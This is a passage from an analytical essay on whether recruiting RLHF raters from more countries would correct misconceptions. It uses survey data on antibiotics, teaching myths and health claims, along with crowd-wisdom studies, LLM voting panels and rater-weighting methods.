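For *Antibiotic Resistance* (2015), the World Health Organization asked 9,772 people in twelve countries which conditions antibiotics can treat. 64% said antibiotics can treat colds and flu, 30% said they can't and 6% didn't know. The false answer led in eleven countries, most strongly in Sudan, where 80% gave it. The true answer led only in Nigeria, by 47% to 44%. Nigerians would have to make up more than nine tenths of a pool drawn from these countries for the true answer to lead.

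WHO describes its figures as estimates. Interviewers stopped people in the street in five countries, and an online panel answered in the other seven. The wording also makes some yes answers hard to interpret, because a person whose doctor once gave them antibiotics for a cold might only be reporting what doctors do.

European surveys have separate questions about viruses and colds. *The evil virus cell* reports the wrong and unsure answers to the European Union's 2016 survey, and the right answers can be calculated from these. In late 2022, interviewers for *Knowledge, attitudes and behaviors on antimicrobial resistance among general public* (2023) asked similar questions of 8,221 people in the capitals of fourteen countries outside the Union, from Albania to Uzbekistan. The last column of the table excludes people who were unsure.

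| Survey | Do antibiotics work against | Right | Wrong | Unsure | Error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union, 2016 | Viruses | 43% | 46% | 11% | 52% |
| European Union, 2016 | Colds and flu | 56% | 36% | 8% | 39% |
| Fourteen capitals, 2022 | Viruses | 39% | 43% | 18% | 52% |
| Fourteen capitals, 2022 | Colds | 36% | 50% | 14% | 58% |

If raters had chosen the same answers as these respondents, a pool from the European Union in 2016 would have narrowly rewarded a false answer about viruses and clearly rewarded a true one about colds. Some people evidently knew that antibiotics don't help with a cold but didn't know why. A pool from the fourteen capitals would have rewarded the false answer to both questions.

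Averages for Europe also hide large differences between countries. In 2016 the share of people who wrongly said that antibiotics kill viruses ranged from 22% in Sweden to 63% in Austria. In Japan, only about 22% of 3,390 people gave the right answer in 2017, according to *Public knowledge and perception about antimicrobials and antimicrobial resistance in Japan*. Adding Swedish raters to a Japanese pool would therefore help a good deal, and much more than adding Austrian raters would.

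Prescribing habits probably did much to spread the belief. In the fourteen capitals, people who had taken antibiotics in the past year most often gave cold symptoms as the reason, and 53% of them had got their latest course from a medical practitioner. Colds usually clear up within a week or two without treatment, so patients who take antibiotics for one can easily credit the pills.

*Healthcare workers' knowledge, attitudes and behaviours with respect to antibiotics* reports that 97.5% of health workers surveyed in 30 European countries in 2019 knew that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Patients can still conclude the opposite when a doctor prescribes antibiotics as a precaution or to satisfy someone who asked for them.

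### Teachers' beliefs about the brain

Professional training doesn't always remove a misconception and sometimes passes one on. In a 2014 review, *Neuroscience and education*, Paul Howard-Jones compiled surveys of teachers in Britain, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and China. In every country, 93% to 97% of teachers agreed that people learn better when teaching matches their preferred learning style, such as visual or auditory. Experiments that match lessons to pupils' styles have not found a reliable benefit.

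On average, about 96% of these teachers held the false belief, so no mix of them could cancel it. Yet a developer who wanted experts to judge answers about schooling might well recruit teachers. The idea became popular in the later twentieth century, and teachers could pick it up from training courses, books and commercial teaching materials. As a result, the error is nearly as uniform across these five countries as a universal error would be, although it is not universal.

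The teachers were more divided over the claim that people mostly use only 10% of their brains. Agreement ranged from 43% in Greece to 59% in China, with Britain at 48%. Teachers could also answer that they didn't know, so the false answer could be the most common one even where fewer than half agreed. The surveys weren't representative of all teachers in each country.

Knowing more about a subject may not protect people from false beliefs about it. When Sanne Dekker and colleagues surveyed 242 British and Dutch teachers in 2012, those who knew more about the brain believed more myths about it. This may be because teachers who are interested in the brain read more about it, and some of what they read is wrong.

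### Health claims in the 2026 Edelman survey

The Edelman Trust Institute surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of 16 countries in late February and early March 2026 for its *2026 Edelman Trust Barometer Special Report* (2026), with quotas for age, gender and region. In all the countries except China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, respondents also marked six health claims as true, false or "I don't know". The table gives the averages for those 13 countries, each counted equally.

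| Claim | True | Don't know | False | Countries where "true" led "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal protein is healthier than plant protein | 32% | 30% | 37% | 6 |
| Fluoride in water is harmful or unhelpful to health | 32% | 33% | 36% | 6 |
| The risks of childhood vaccinations outweigh the benefits | 31% | 18% | 52% | 1 |
| Raw milk is healthier than pasteurised milk | 28% | 28% | 43% | 2 |
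| Paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism | 25% | 39% | 37% | 4 |
| Vaccines are a means of population control | 25% | 17% | 58% | 0 |

On average across the 13 countries, more people rejected each of the six claims than accepted it, so a rater pool drawn equally from those countries would favour the true answer on all six. This is consistent with the institute's main finding that 70% of people believe at least one of the claims. If the beliefs were independent, these acceptance rates would leave about 87% of people with at least one. The actual figure is lower because people who accept one claim are more likely to accept others, and 29% of respondents accepted three or more.

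The institute belongs to Edelman, a global communications firm (CIDRAP, *New global health misinformation survey reveals deep divides*). In a Fortune commentary (2026), Edelman told chief executives and health communicators that they "must wake up to this radical new reality". A firm that advises clients on communication has an interest in making the problem look large and new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The health misinformation crisis is bigger than anyone thought*, also presents the 70% as a result from all 16 countries. The percentages for each claim are more useful, and the institute published them for every country where it asked.

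Some of the six claims are not clear misconceptions. Whether animal protein is healthier depends on the foods and the person eating them, and fluoride is harmful at high enough doses. A rater who disagrees with the expected answer on either subject may have a reasonable point. Disagreement is much harder to justify on the claims about raw milk and population control.

The effect of adding raters from other countries depends on which countries they come from. Americans rejected the fluoride claim by 49% to 26%, while Indians accepted it by 54% to 24%. In a pool drawn from the two countries, more raters would accept the claim than reject it once Indians made up more than about 43%. Indian respondents accepted five of the six claims more often than they rejected them, so adding raters from most of the other countries would improve an Indian pool, but adding Indian raters could make an American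 pool worse.

The claim linking paracetamol in pregnancy to autism was still new to many people when they were surveyed about it. In September 2025 President Trump had told pregnant women to avoid the drug, citing a link that research hasn't established. About six months later, 52% of Americans rejected the claim and 25% were unsure. In Japan 65% were unsure. Many South Koreans were also unsure, but more accepted the claim (30%) than rejected it (24%). A claim may reach some countries before the rebuttals do, although one survey can't show that this happened here.

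University graduates were as likely as non-graduates to think that the risks of childhood vaccinations outweigh the benefits (31% in both groups). Graduates were less often unsure and more often rejected the claim, so the correct view had a slightly larger lead among them.

Age mattered more than country. More respondents aged 18 to 34 accepted than rejected the fluoride claim (39% to 31%) and the claim about animal protein (42% to 34%), while those aged 55 and over rejected all six claims more often than they accepted them. About three quarters of the InstructGPT raters who answered OpenAI's survey were under 35, so recruiting older people might have improved that pool's judgement of these claims more than recruiting from another country.

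### Sorting questions by level and spread

The National Science Board's table of correct answers by country, which supplied the figures on evolution, also covers nine other questions. These can be sorted by level, which is the average percentage of correct answers across the countries, and by spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest percentages. The European Union counts as one country, and the antibiotics row leaves out Japan, where the survey asked about "antibodies" instead.

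| Correct answer | Countries | Level | Lowest | Highest | Spread | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth goes around the Sun | 7 | 79% | EU, 66% | Canada, 87% | 21 | 73% |
| The centre of the Earth is very hot | 9 | 78% | China, 47% | Canada, 93% | 46 | 85% |
| The continents move | 11 | 71% | India, 32% | Canada, 91% | 59 | 81% |
| Humans developed from earlier animals | 9 | 63% | Russia, 44% | Japan, 78% | 34 | 52% |
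| Not all radioactivity is man-made | 9 | 54% | Malaysia, 20% | Israel, 76% | 56 | 70% |
| The universe began with a huge explosion | 6 | 51% | India, 34% | Canada, 68% | 34 | 39% |
| The father's gene decides a baby's sex | 10 | 49% | Russia, 22% | Israel, 72% | 50 | 59% |
| Electrons are smaller than atoms | 11 | 41% | China, 22% | Israel, 60% | 38 | 48% |
| Antibiotics don't kill viruses | 10 | 39% | Malaysia, 16% | Switzerland, 56% | 40 | 51% |
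| Lasers don't work by focusing sound waves | 9 | 38% | China, 19% | Israel, 67% | 48 | 45% |

When the share of people who know the right answer is high and varies little between countries, a developer can combine raters from those countries in any proportions without losing the correct majority. For example, at least 66% of respondents in every country where researchers asked the question knew that the Earth goes around the Sun.

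When the average share of correct answers is high but varies widely between countries, mixing raters can correct the errors of countries where fewer people answer correctly. Only 32% of Indians and 40% of Russians agreed that the continents move, but in an equal mix of all the countries the figure would be 71%. For an American pool, the same mix would lower the figure from 81% to 71%, which is still a correct majority.

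When the average across pools is low, mixing can make the better pools less accurate. On antibiotics, an American pool would fall from 51% correct to 39% in an equal mix. This mix leaves out Japan, whose figure is missing. Including Japan with the 22% from the 2017 survey would lower the result to 37%.

Replacing an American pool with an equal mix would raise the percentage correct on three of the ten questions and lower it on seven. It would rise above 50% on the question about the origin of the universe and fall below 50% on those about antibiotics and the father's gene. This looks like an unfavourable exchange of false beliefs in real data. More than half of Israeli respondents answered correctly on every question, so diversifying an Israeli pool in this way could not have added any correct majorities and might have lost some.

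The comparison is rough because the surveys date from 2003 to 2016, used different methods, and worded some questions differently. A large spread may also come from one or two countries. On the temperature of the Earth's centre, for example, seven of the nine were at 75% or higher. An equal mix is only one possible pool, and few developers recruit as many people in Switzerland as in India.

### Wrong answers and "don't know"

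A level below one half doesn't prove that most people with an opinion were wrong, because people who said that they didn't know also count as not correct. If c is the share who answered correctly and d the share who didn't know, then 1 − c − d answered wrongly. The true answer leads whenever c is larger than that, or

d > 1 − 2c.

In Northern Ireland in 1998, according to ARK (2003), 44% of people correctly rejected the statement that antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria, 39% accepted it and 17% didn't know. With 44% correct, the correct answer leads only if more than 12% are unsure, so it led here. Excluding those who didn't know, 47% were wrong. But the false answer led among men, by 44% to 39%, and among people aged 65 and over, by 47% to 27%.

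The same correction changes how the National Science Board's table should be read. On the question about the father's gene, 49.4% of the equal mix were correct, so correct answers would outnumber wrong ones if just over 1% of people were unsure. The apparent loss there is probably not real. On the electron question, about 17% would have to be unsure, which seems quite likely for a question about atomic physics. Many people may not know the answer, in which case a low share of correct answers would reflect ignorance rather than a misconception.

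On the antibiotics question, the correct answer would lead in the equal mix only if more than about 23% were unsure. The unsure share was 11% in the European Union in 2016, 17% in Northern Ireland and 18% in the fourteen capitals, so the false answer would probably lead. In Malaysia, the correct answer would lead only if 68% were unsure. Among Americans, it led regardless of how many were unsure, because 51% chose it. Mixing could therefore still make an American pool worse on this question, even after allowing for unsure answers.

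Published summaries often don't distinguish ignorance from misconception. Opatowski, Fegueux and Randriamampianina (2025), in *Antibiotic Resistance*, report that two in five French adults in 2024 were unaware that antibiotics don't work against flu, and call this a misconception. Some of those adults may only have been unsure, in which case fewer than 40% of people with an opinion were wrong.

Survey respondents also have a different task from raters, since they hear a short statement and say whether it is true. Some people tend to agree with whatever they hear, which would lower the scores for false statements. The statements about radioactivity, lasers and antibiotics were all false, and their scores averaged 44%, against 59% for the other six. The topics could also explain the difference. Some countries replaced the statement about the father's gene with a false one about the mother's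 gene, and they scored higher on average than the countries that kept the original.

As with the statements about purposes in nature, people may agree with a false claim in a survey more often than raters would choose it when the true answer is beside it. Survey figures are more useful for finding questions that a developer should test on actual raters than for predicting exactly how often those raters will be wrong.

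### Beliefs that move between classes

Teaching can make a false belief that leads in a rater pool fall behind the correct one. In 2009, 36% of Europeans knew that antibiotics don't kill viruses, according to *New Eurobarometer results show that large numbers of Europeans are still unaware*, from the European Union's disease-control agency, ECDC. The figure rose to 43% in 2016 and 50% in early 2022. The false answer was more common than the correct one in 2016, but by 2022 it could at most have tied with it.

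Part of the rise may have come from differences in how the surveys were done. The National Science Board gives 46% for the European Union in 2005, but for a slightly different statement and fewer member countries. Even surveys of the same countries can disagree widely. *Comparing public attitudes, knowledge, beliefs and behaviours towards antibiotics and antimicrobial resistance* pooled eight Australian and British studies. On average, 29% of respondents thought that antibiotics help against viral infections, but the results varied so much that the plausible range for that average was 18% to 40%.

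*Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practices towards Antibiotics, Antimicrobial Resistance, and Antibiotic Consumption* found that the share of people in Kazakhstan who believed antibiotics kill viruses fell from 64.7% in 2022 to 55.8% in 2024. Over the same two years, the share who remembered receiving information about unnecessary antibiotic use rose from 37.3% to 52.9%. The information may have caused the decline, but most people still held the false belief in 2024.

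Beliefs can also spread beyond the places where they began, as the blood-type theory did, and the claim about paracetamol has reached people in many countries. A developer who chose countries because their raters rejected a claim could therefore find a few years later that many raters there accepted it. If a false belief disappeared from a country, older preference data from that country would still reward it.

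Language models may change what future raters believe. In the Edelman survey, 35% of respondents across the 16 countries used AI to manage their health, most of them for quick answers to general questions. Among people who accepted at least three of the six health claims, 46% had let AI platforms influence their health decisions, compared with 13% of those who accepted none. The first group was also more open to influence from friends, government officials and untrained people on social media, so their trust doesn't seem specific to AI. But a model that learned a popular health myth from its raters could repeat it to many people who already partly believe it, and some of them may later work as raters.

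## What mixed crowds and mixed rater pools have shown

Surveys can suggest which false beliefs a mixed pool would share, but respondents answer alone. Psychologists have tested mixed crowds more directly by averaging the answers within diverse and uniform groups and checking which average was closer to the truth.

### Crowds of mixed background

In *Demographically diverse crowds are typically not much wiser than homogeneous crowds*, de Oliveira and Nisbett (2018) used simulations and seven surveys to find out when a small, socially diverse crowd is more accurate than a uniform one. According to the University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* (2018), participants completed nine tasks, such as predicting the score of a football game between rivals or the votes for presidential candidates. The researchers then averaged the estimates of eight people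 at a time to form diverse and uniform crowds.

One study found that a diverse crowd does better only if social identity predicts people's judgement, with at least a moderate effect, and the groups' average estimates fall on opposite sides of the truth. Its surveys suggest that real tasks rarely meet these conditions. Diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, but typically by a very small margin.

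An invented example shows why all three conditions matter. Suppose the estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 20. If a crowd of eight is off by b on average, its typical error (the root mean square) is √(b² + 20²/8). The table gives this error for crowds drawn from group A, from group B, and equally from both.

| Average error of A and B | A alone | B alone | Half A, half B |
|---|---|---|---|
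| +1 and −1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| +5 and −5 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.1 |
| +20 and −20 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| +5 and +15 | 8.7 | 16.6 | 12.2 |

When the groups barely differ, nearly all the error comes from differences between individuals, which mixing doesn't reduce. Mixing helps a lot when the groups are far apart and on opposite sides of the truth. When both groups guess too high, the mixed crowd is more accurate than B but less accurate than A, so a developer who already had A's raters would do better to use only those raters.

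Most people expect diversity to improve a crowd's accuracy more than it does. In *Overestimating the wisdom of socially diverse crowds*, De Oliveira Chen and Nisbett asked people whether a mixed or a uniform crowd would be more accurate. Fifty-eight percent chose the mixed crowd for a political prediction, and 84% chose it for predicting how many people at a festival planned to attend a women's folk show. The researchers also had participants guess what each social group would say, then treated the guesses as real estimates. Even with these imagined estimates, mixed crowds did no better on politics or football, and they reduced the error on the folk show by only about a quarter.

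These studies give good reason to doubt that any demographic mixture will improve any judgement. They are weaker evidence about misconceptions, because nationality can predict a false belief much better than party or gender predicts a guess about football. For example, Austrians were much more likely than Swedes to say that antibiotics kill viruses. When a pool mixes raters from different countries, the condition least likely to be met is that the groups err in different directions.

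### From estimates to choices

Raters usually choose between answers instead of estimating a number, and errors that cancel in an average don't always cancel in a vote. Suppose the true percentage of something is 10, but 60% of raters think it is 16 and the other 40% think it is 1. Their average estimate is 10. But if a model offers 10 and 16 as answers, 60% of the raters choose 16, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher.

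Combining estimates from two groups that are both wrong can produce a correct average, but a vote between two answers will still come out wrong if most people in each group choose the wrong one.

Asking for a choice can introduce its own bias. In *Intuitive Biases in Choice versus Estimation*, Simmons, Nelson and colleagues (2011) had fans bet more than $20,000 over a season of American football. The fans predicted results against a point spread, the number of points by which the favourite had to win for a bet on it to pay. The spreads put favourites at a disadvantage, yet the fans chose favourites more often than underdogs, even when they knew about the disadvantage. The bias grew over the season. When the crowd estimated the difference in points instead, its predictions were unbiased and more accurate.

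The fans seem to have answered an easier question, which team was better, and then adjusted too little for the point spread. A rater may likewise judge which answer sounds better and adjust too little for a doubtful fact. The small gains De Oliveira and Nisbett found from averaging may therefore overstate how much mixing raters improves choices, at least within one country.

### COVID-19 headlines in sixteen countries

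The largest international evidence comes from Arechar, Allen and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*. They recruited 34,286 social media users. Most said whether they would share headlines, and only 8,527 rated the headlines' accuracy. Each of these raters scored ten true and ten false headlines about COVID-19, drawn from a set of 15 true and 30 false ones, on a scale from 1 (extremely inaccurate) to 6 (extremely accurate).

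Participants in India believed the false headlines more than twice as much as participants in the United Kingdom did. Belief in the true headlines varied much less between countries. In every country, though, participants on average rated the true headlines considerably more accurate than the false ones.

Arechar and colleagues then measured how well small crowds could tell true headlines from false ones. They averaged the ratings of randomly chosen people from one country and calculated the probability that a randomly chosen true headline would score higher than a randomly chosen false one, a measure called the AUC (area under the curve). Guessing would give 50%. Ten ratings per headline gave more than 80% in all sixteen countries, and fifteen gave more than 90% in almost all.

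People in a country can believe many false headlines and still rate true ones higher. Suppose that people in a trusting country give true headlines an average of 70 out of 100 and false ones 55, while people in a sceptical country give them 50 and 25. If a website labels everything rated below 50 as false, it will miss the typical false headline when it uses the trusting country's ratings. But people in both countries rate the typical true headline above the typical false one.

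Preference data depend on this ordering, because a reward model learns only which answer each rater chose. A rater who finds every claim 20 points more believable than other people do will still make the same choices. So raters from a country where people believe more false headlines may still be good at comparing answers.

The level of belief matters again if different people score different answers on a scale. In the invented example, raters in the trusting country give the false headline 55, and raters in the sceptical country give the true one 50. If each headline had raters from only one of those countries, the false one could score higher. A developer who collects separate scores from a mixed pool should either have the same raters score both answers or correct for how generous each rater is.

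These results still don't show that small crowds can be trusted on misconceptions. Arechar and colleagues deliberately used clearly true and clearly false headlines, many from the World Health Organization's list of myths and from fact-checking websites. They also compared headlines on different subjects, whereas raters typically choose between two answers to the same question. Many people who can tell that a wild claim about a vaccine is less plausible than ordinary health news would still pick the wrong one of two sensible-sounding answers about antibiotics.

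An AUC of 90% can also include a few persistent errors. With 30 false headlines, the AUC would be exactly 90% if 27 always scored below every true headline and the other three always scored above every true headline. More ratings would make those three errors more certain.

The researchers formed every crowd within a single country, so they didn't test whether mixing countries helps. But their results suggest other ways to choose raters. In every country, people were better at telling true headlines from false ones if they did better on puzzles with tempting wrong answers (such as the bat-and-ball problem), passed more attention checks, or cared more about accuracy when sharing news.

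These associations were modest. The gap between the ratings of true and false headlines was wider by 3.4 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in puzzle performance, 4.0 for attention and 4.9 for caring about accuracy. A college degree was a weaker predictor, at 1.6 points. Younger people did worse on average, consistent with the age differences in the Edelman survey of health claims.

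### Mixing intuition with analysis

Diversity can reduce shared error if people reach their answers in different ways. Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, randomly assigned people to think carefully, to follow their intuition, or to answer without special instructions. In the first experiment, 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events. The intuitive group had seven seconds for each question, and the others had no time limit. In the second, 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 matches at the 2018 football World Cup. In the third, 3,695 Americans each estimated one person's weight from a photograph.

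The researchers then formed crowds from each group, and mixed crowds that were half analytical and half intuitive. The table gives the average error of their largest crowds. For football, the error is the distance from the probabilities implied by betting odds.

| Task | Crowd size | Analytical | Intuitive | No instructions | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical dates (years) | 48 | 87.7 | 82.0 | 78.6 | 52.3 |
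| Football (percentage points) | 31 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 15.7 | 10.5 |
| Weight (pounds) | 30 | 27.2 | 33.5 | 28.8 | 19.8 |

The half-and-half crowds were clearly the best on every task. They also did better when Keck and Tang checked the football forecasts against the actual results. In the weight task, adding intuitive people helped even though their individual estimates were off by an average of 39.5 pounds, compared with 31.6 for analytical people.

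People's errors were less correlated when one person thought analytically and the other intuitively. In the football experiment, the correlation was 0.41 for these mixed pairs, compared with 0.79 for two analytical thinkers and 0.83 for two intuitive ones. For historical dates, the correlation for mixed pairs was about zero. In a large crowd split evenly between the two styles, half the pairs still share a style, so the average correlation for football was about 0.61, which is lower than in either uniform crowd but still high.

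The size of the gain suggests that the analytical and intuitive crowds often erred in opposite directions. If they had always erred in the same direction, the mixed crowd's error for historical dates would have been roughly the average of theirs, or about 85 years, but it was only 52. Demographic groups in the Michigan surveys rarely erred in opposite directions.

Mixing careful and hasty raters may not always help. Keck and Tang warn that intuition may add too much error to tasks such as formal logic. Most people's first answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle is wrong, so adding hurried raters would increase the share of wrong answers. People who learned the false belief about antibiotics will probably give the same answer in seven seconds as in seven minutes.

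The experiment also varied how people thought rather than who took part, so it doesn't test whether a developer should recruit people who are naturally intuitive or analytical. It shows that people with similar backgrounds can make different mistakes if they work differently, which suggests varying raters' methods as well as their nationalities. For example, some raters could answer the question before seeing the model's answers, while others compare the answers directly. Nobody has shown that this would have the same effect on preference data.

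### Preference data from different pools

Two groups of raters can disagree often but seldom prefer opposite answers. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared highly educated internal raters, who had completed several rounds of training, with raters hired from the general public. Both groups judged the same 209 pairs of answers from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese language model, on subjects such as general knowledge and mathematics. Raters could choose either answer or call the two equal.

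The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%, or about nine pairs. In most of the remaining cases, then, one group had a preference and the other saw no difference. So replacing one group with the other would have reversed few of the training labels. But the comparison doesn't show which group was right about those nine pairs, or how often both groups chose the same false answer.

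Researchers have collected much larger international datasets, mainly to study what people want from a model. In PRISM (Kirk et al., 2024), 1,500 people in 75 countries held about 8,000 conversations with language models and scored the answers. Many of the conversations were about values or controversial subjects. Participants also rated how factual the answers seemed, but a person with a misconception could easily rate a false answer as fully factual.

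In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in five countries and found that people's preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading language models. They then released Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by raters in those countries. This dataset and PRISM are strong evidence that a narrow pool misses much of what people value, but neither shows whether a broader pool makes a model's factual claims more accurate.

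*Truth Knows No Language* (2025) compared models' truthfulness across languages without changing the raters. It used professional translations of TruthfulQA, the benchmark of common misconceptions, to test 12 open models in English, Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, though the differences were smaller than the researchers had expected. These differences could come from the amount of Basque text in a model's training data as easily as from its raters. A translated test also mostly checks for myths familiar to the writers of the English one, so a model could do well in Basque and still repeat a Basque myth.

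### Errors that every candidate answer contains

Raters can't reject an error that appears in every answer they see. If both answers say that antibiotics cure colds, even a pool of only doctors will choose one of them, probably the clearer one. The reward model then learns about writing from the comparison, but not that the claim about antibiotics is false.

How often this happens depends on the model that writes the answers. If it repeats a false belief with probability q, and writes its answers independently, the share of pairs with one true and one false answer is

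2q(1 − q).

If a model repeats a myth 95% of the time, raters comparing two of its answers can choose between the myth and the truth in only 9.5% of pairs. In about 90% of pairs, both answers are false. Asking for more answers helps a little. With four answers, all are still false 81% of the time, and with nine, 63%. If the model always repeats the myth, the choice of raters makes no difference.

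By the same formula, if a model gives the true answer 99% of the time, only about 2% of pairs give raters a chance to choose the myth, which limits the damage they can do. Raters' beliefs have the most influence on questions where the model gives each answer about half the time. To find out whether a more diverse pool would help, a developer could therefore start by asking the model the same factual question many times and checking how much its answers vary.

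Zhang and colleagues also found that when candidate answers were too similar, existing ways of collecting preferences failed to capture how people's values differed, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary worldwide. For example, a person who wants a more traditional answer can't show it by choosing between two secular ones. The researchers recommend negatively correlated sampling, which makes each answer to a prompt less likely to resemble the others. They found that simple changes to the prompt could achieve this and greatly improved how well alignment methods learned varied preferences.

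More varied answers to factual questions can help or hurt. If a model nearly always repeats a myth and most raters know the truth, asking it for a contrasting answer gives raters something better to choose. But if the model is usually right and most raters hold the misconception, variety gives them more chances to reward a false answer. On settled facts, a developer would do better to vary the tone and emphasis of answers, and vary the claims only when raters are likely to know which is true.

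### Panels of language models

Developers who replace raters with language models might hope to get diversity by combining models from different companies. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models from 12 developers on 305 multiple-choice questions. Law students and the project's legal team wrote most of the questions, and specialists reviewed them. The models had no internet access.

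A majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Models that got a question wrong chose the same one of the three wrong options 87% of the time on average.

In the study by Manrique and colleagues, the 15 models were right about 75% of the time on average, and their majority vote did better than 11 of them. Voting was therefore considerably better than picking a model at random. The researchers conclude that majority voting does not help, but this is true only in comparison with the strongest models. Shared errors removed more than half of the possible gain, since the majority of 15 models with that average accuracy would have been right about 98% of the time if their mistakes had been independent.

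The panel's models also varied widely in quality. The weakest, Command R from 2024, scored 57.7%, yet its vote counted as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. The result doesn't rule out that a panel of only the best models, or one with weighted votes, could do better. But a developer needs questions with known answers to find out which models deserve more weight, just as with human raters.

Models from different companies often made similar choices. When the researchers grouped the models by how often they agreed, Anthropic's Claude Opus was closer to Google's Gemini than to Claude Sonnet, and the groups reflected ability more than manufacturer. This is partly inevitable, because models that are usually right must often agree. Still, a developer can't assume that models from different companies will make different mistakes, as the study of nine AI judges also found.

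Some of the hardest questions were flawed. A few referred to a document that the models didn't have, one concerned a court ruling from after their training, and one had an answer option that contradicted itself. Only five of the 305 questions were missed by every model, so these flaws can't explain most of the shared errors. Still, when many models choose the same wrong answer, the cause isn't always a misconception.

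The models did worse when they had to write their own answers. On 737 such questions, none scored above 0.451 out of 1 for factual agreement with an expert's answer. Models that scored higher for relevance to the question tended to score lower for correctness (a rank correlation of −0.46). For example, Qwen 2.5 72B had the highest relevance score, 0.824, but scored only 0.340 for correctness. Raters without legal training could well prefer its answers, and recruiting such raters from more countries would not add the knowledge of Colombian law needed to spot the errors.

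### The missing experiment

A direct test would be to train reward models on the choices of differently composed pools and measure how truthful the resulting language models are. No such experiment appears to be well known, although a company may have run one privately. Comparing existing models can't replace it because, as Coyne points out, developers differ widely in who their raters are, what instructions they give them, how they check the work and how they combine the judgements. If one company's model were more truthful than another's, the nationality of its raters would be only one of many possible reasons.

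Researchers could begin cheaply with Community Alignment by finding comparisons in which one answer contains a factual error and the other corrects it. Specialists would check the facts, and the researchers would count how often raters in each country chose the error. Even if only 2% of the comparisons were suitable, that would leave about 4,700. This would show how raters' error shares differ between countries, but not what a language model learns from their choices.

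The full experiment could use three countries and 200 questions. For each country, 40 questions would concern misconceptions that are common there and rare in the other two. Another 40 would concern misconceptions common in all three, and most people in all three would get the last 40 right. Researchers would choose the questions by testing raters on actual pairs of answers, because agreement with a survey statement is a poor guide to how people rate answers. They would also record how many people didn't know, to separate ignorance from misconception.

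Specialists would write the true and false answers to each question, matching them for length, tone and confidence. Every rater would see the same pairs, translated where necessary, so that differences between candidate answers couldn't affect the comparison. Pay, instructions and time limits would be the same everywhere. With 50 raters per country for each question, the project would need 30,000 ratings, at most a quarter of the number used to build HelpSteer3-Preference.

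The researchers could then build many pools from the same ratings. They might take 48 ratings per question from one country, 24 from each of two, or 16 from each of three. Keeping the total at 48 would prevent a mixed pool from doing better just because it was larger. An extra pool of raters from one country, all trained in the relevant subjects, would show whether training matters more than nationality.

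The researchers would train a reward model on each pool's choices, using the same starting model and adding the same general preference data. They would repeat the training several times to see how much the results vary by chance. They would then use each reward model to train a copy of the same language model, with the same penalty for drifting from its original behaviour. They would need to record how often the language model gave each false answer before this training, since a model that never produces the true answer can't be rewarded for it.

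The main result should be a list of false beliefs lost and gained, not an average truthfulness score, because the average would stay the same if a model stopped repeating 20 of one country's myths and started repeating 20 of another's. The test should include new wordings of the questions and all the languages the raters use, because a model might correct a myth in one language and repeat it in another.

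Some misconceptions should stay out of the training data. They would test whether a reward model learns from raters who reward well-reasoned corrections on some subjects to score such corrections higher on others. If the language model became more truthful about misconceptions that its raters shared, or about ones they had never judged, a rater pool could correct errors that most of its members would have made.

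## Finding the right answer when most raters are wrong

When most people in every country hold a false belief, recruiting raters from more countries can't make the right answer the majority answer. Some raters may still know the right answer, and a developer could try to recover it by combining the same ratings differently.

The developer would first need to know which majorities to doubt, and a majority's size isn't always a reliable guide. Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, compared majority answers with the correct ones in nine data sets. When nearly all of 40 dermatologists agreed about a skin lesion, they were almost always right. When American football fans unanimously picked the winner of a game, they were right about 70% of the time. Luck decides some games, so those fans weren't necessarily mistaken about anything,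 but a large majority is still more reliable in some subjects than in others.

*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) gives a condition under which agreement does guarantee the truth. It concerns repeated answers from a language model, but the arithmetic applies to raters too. If no false answer ever attracts more than half of the mistaken votes, an answer with over half of all the votes must be true. If one false answer can attract all the mistaken votes, no level of agreement proves anything. A misconception is exactly that kind of answer, and raters who compare two answers have only one way to be wrong. (Borda counting can help the truth when rival myths split the raters, but it has nothing to work with here.)

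### Weighting raters by how often they agree

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for combining doctors' assessments of patients when nobody knew the right answers. Many crowdsourcing projects still use versions of it. A simple version starts by treating the majority answer to each question as true. It scores each rater against those answers, gives the more accurate raters more weight, and works out the answers again. It repeats these steps until nothing changes.

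Suppose five raters answer 20 questions. Anna, Ben and Carl share misconceptions about six of them, and Dina and Emil know the truth about all six. On the other 14, each rater makes one careless mistake, never on the same question as anyone else. The majority is right on those 14 questions and wrong on the other six. Each rater's weight in the table is the log odds of their estimated accuracy, the standard choice if raters make mistakes independently.

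| Raters | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, Ben, Carl | 65% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Dina, Emil | 95% | 65% | 0.62 |

The estimates rank the less accurate raters above the more accurate ones. Dina and Emil look careless because they disagree with the majority on six questions where they are right. On a misconception, a plain vote favours the false answer by 3 to 2, but the weighted odds favour it by about 2,000 to 1. The weights can even overrule a correct majority. If Carl knows the truth about a new question and Anna and Ben don't, three of the five raters choose the true answer, but the weighted odds favour the false one by more than 5 to 1.

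The same ratings would support the opposite conclusion. If the procedure started from the true answers, it would score Dina and Emil at 95%, give them the most weight and keep those answers. When it starts from the majority answers, it reaches the wrong solution, which also fits the ratings better because it makes three raters look reliable instead of two.

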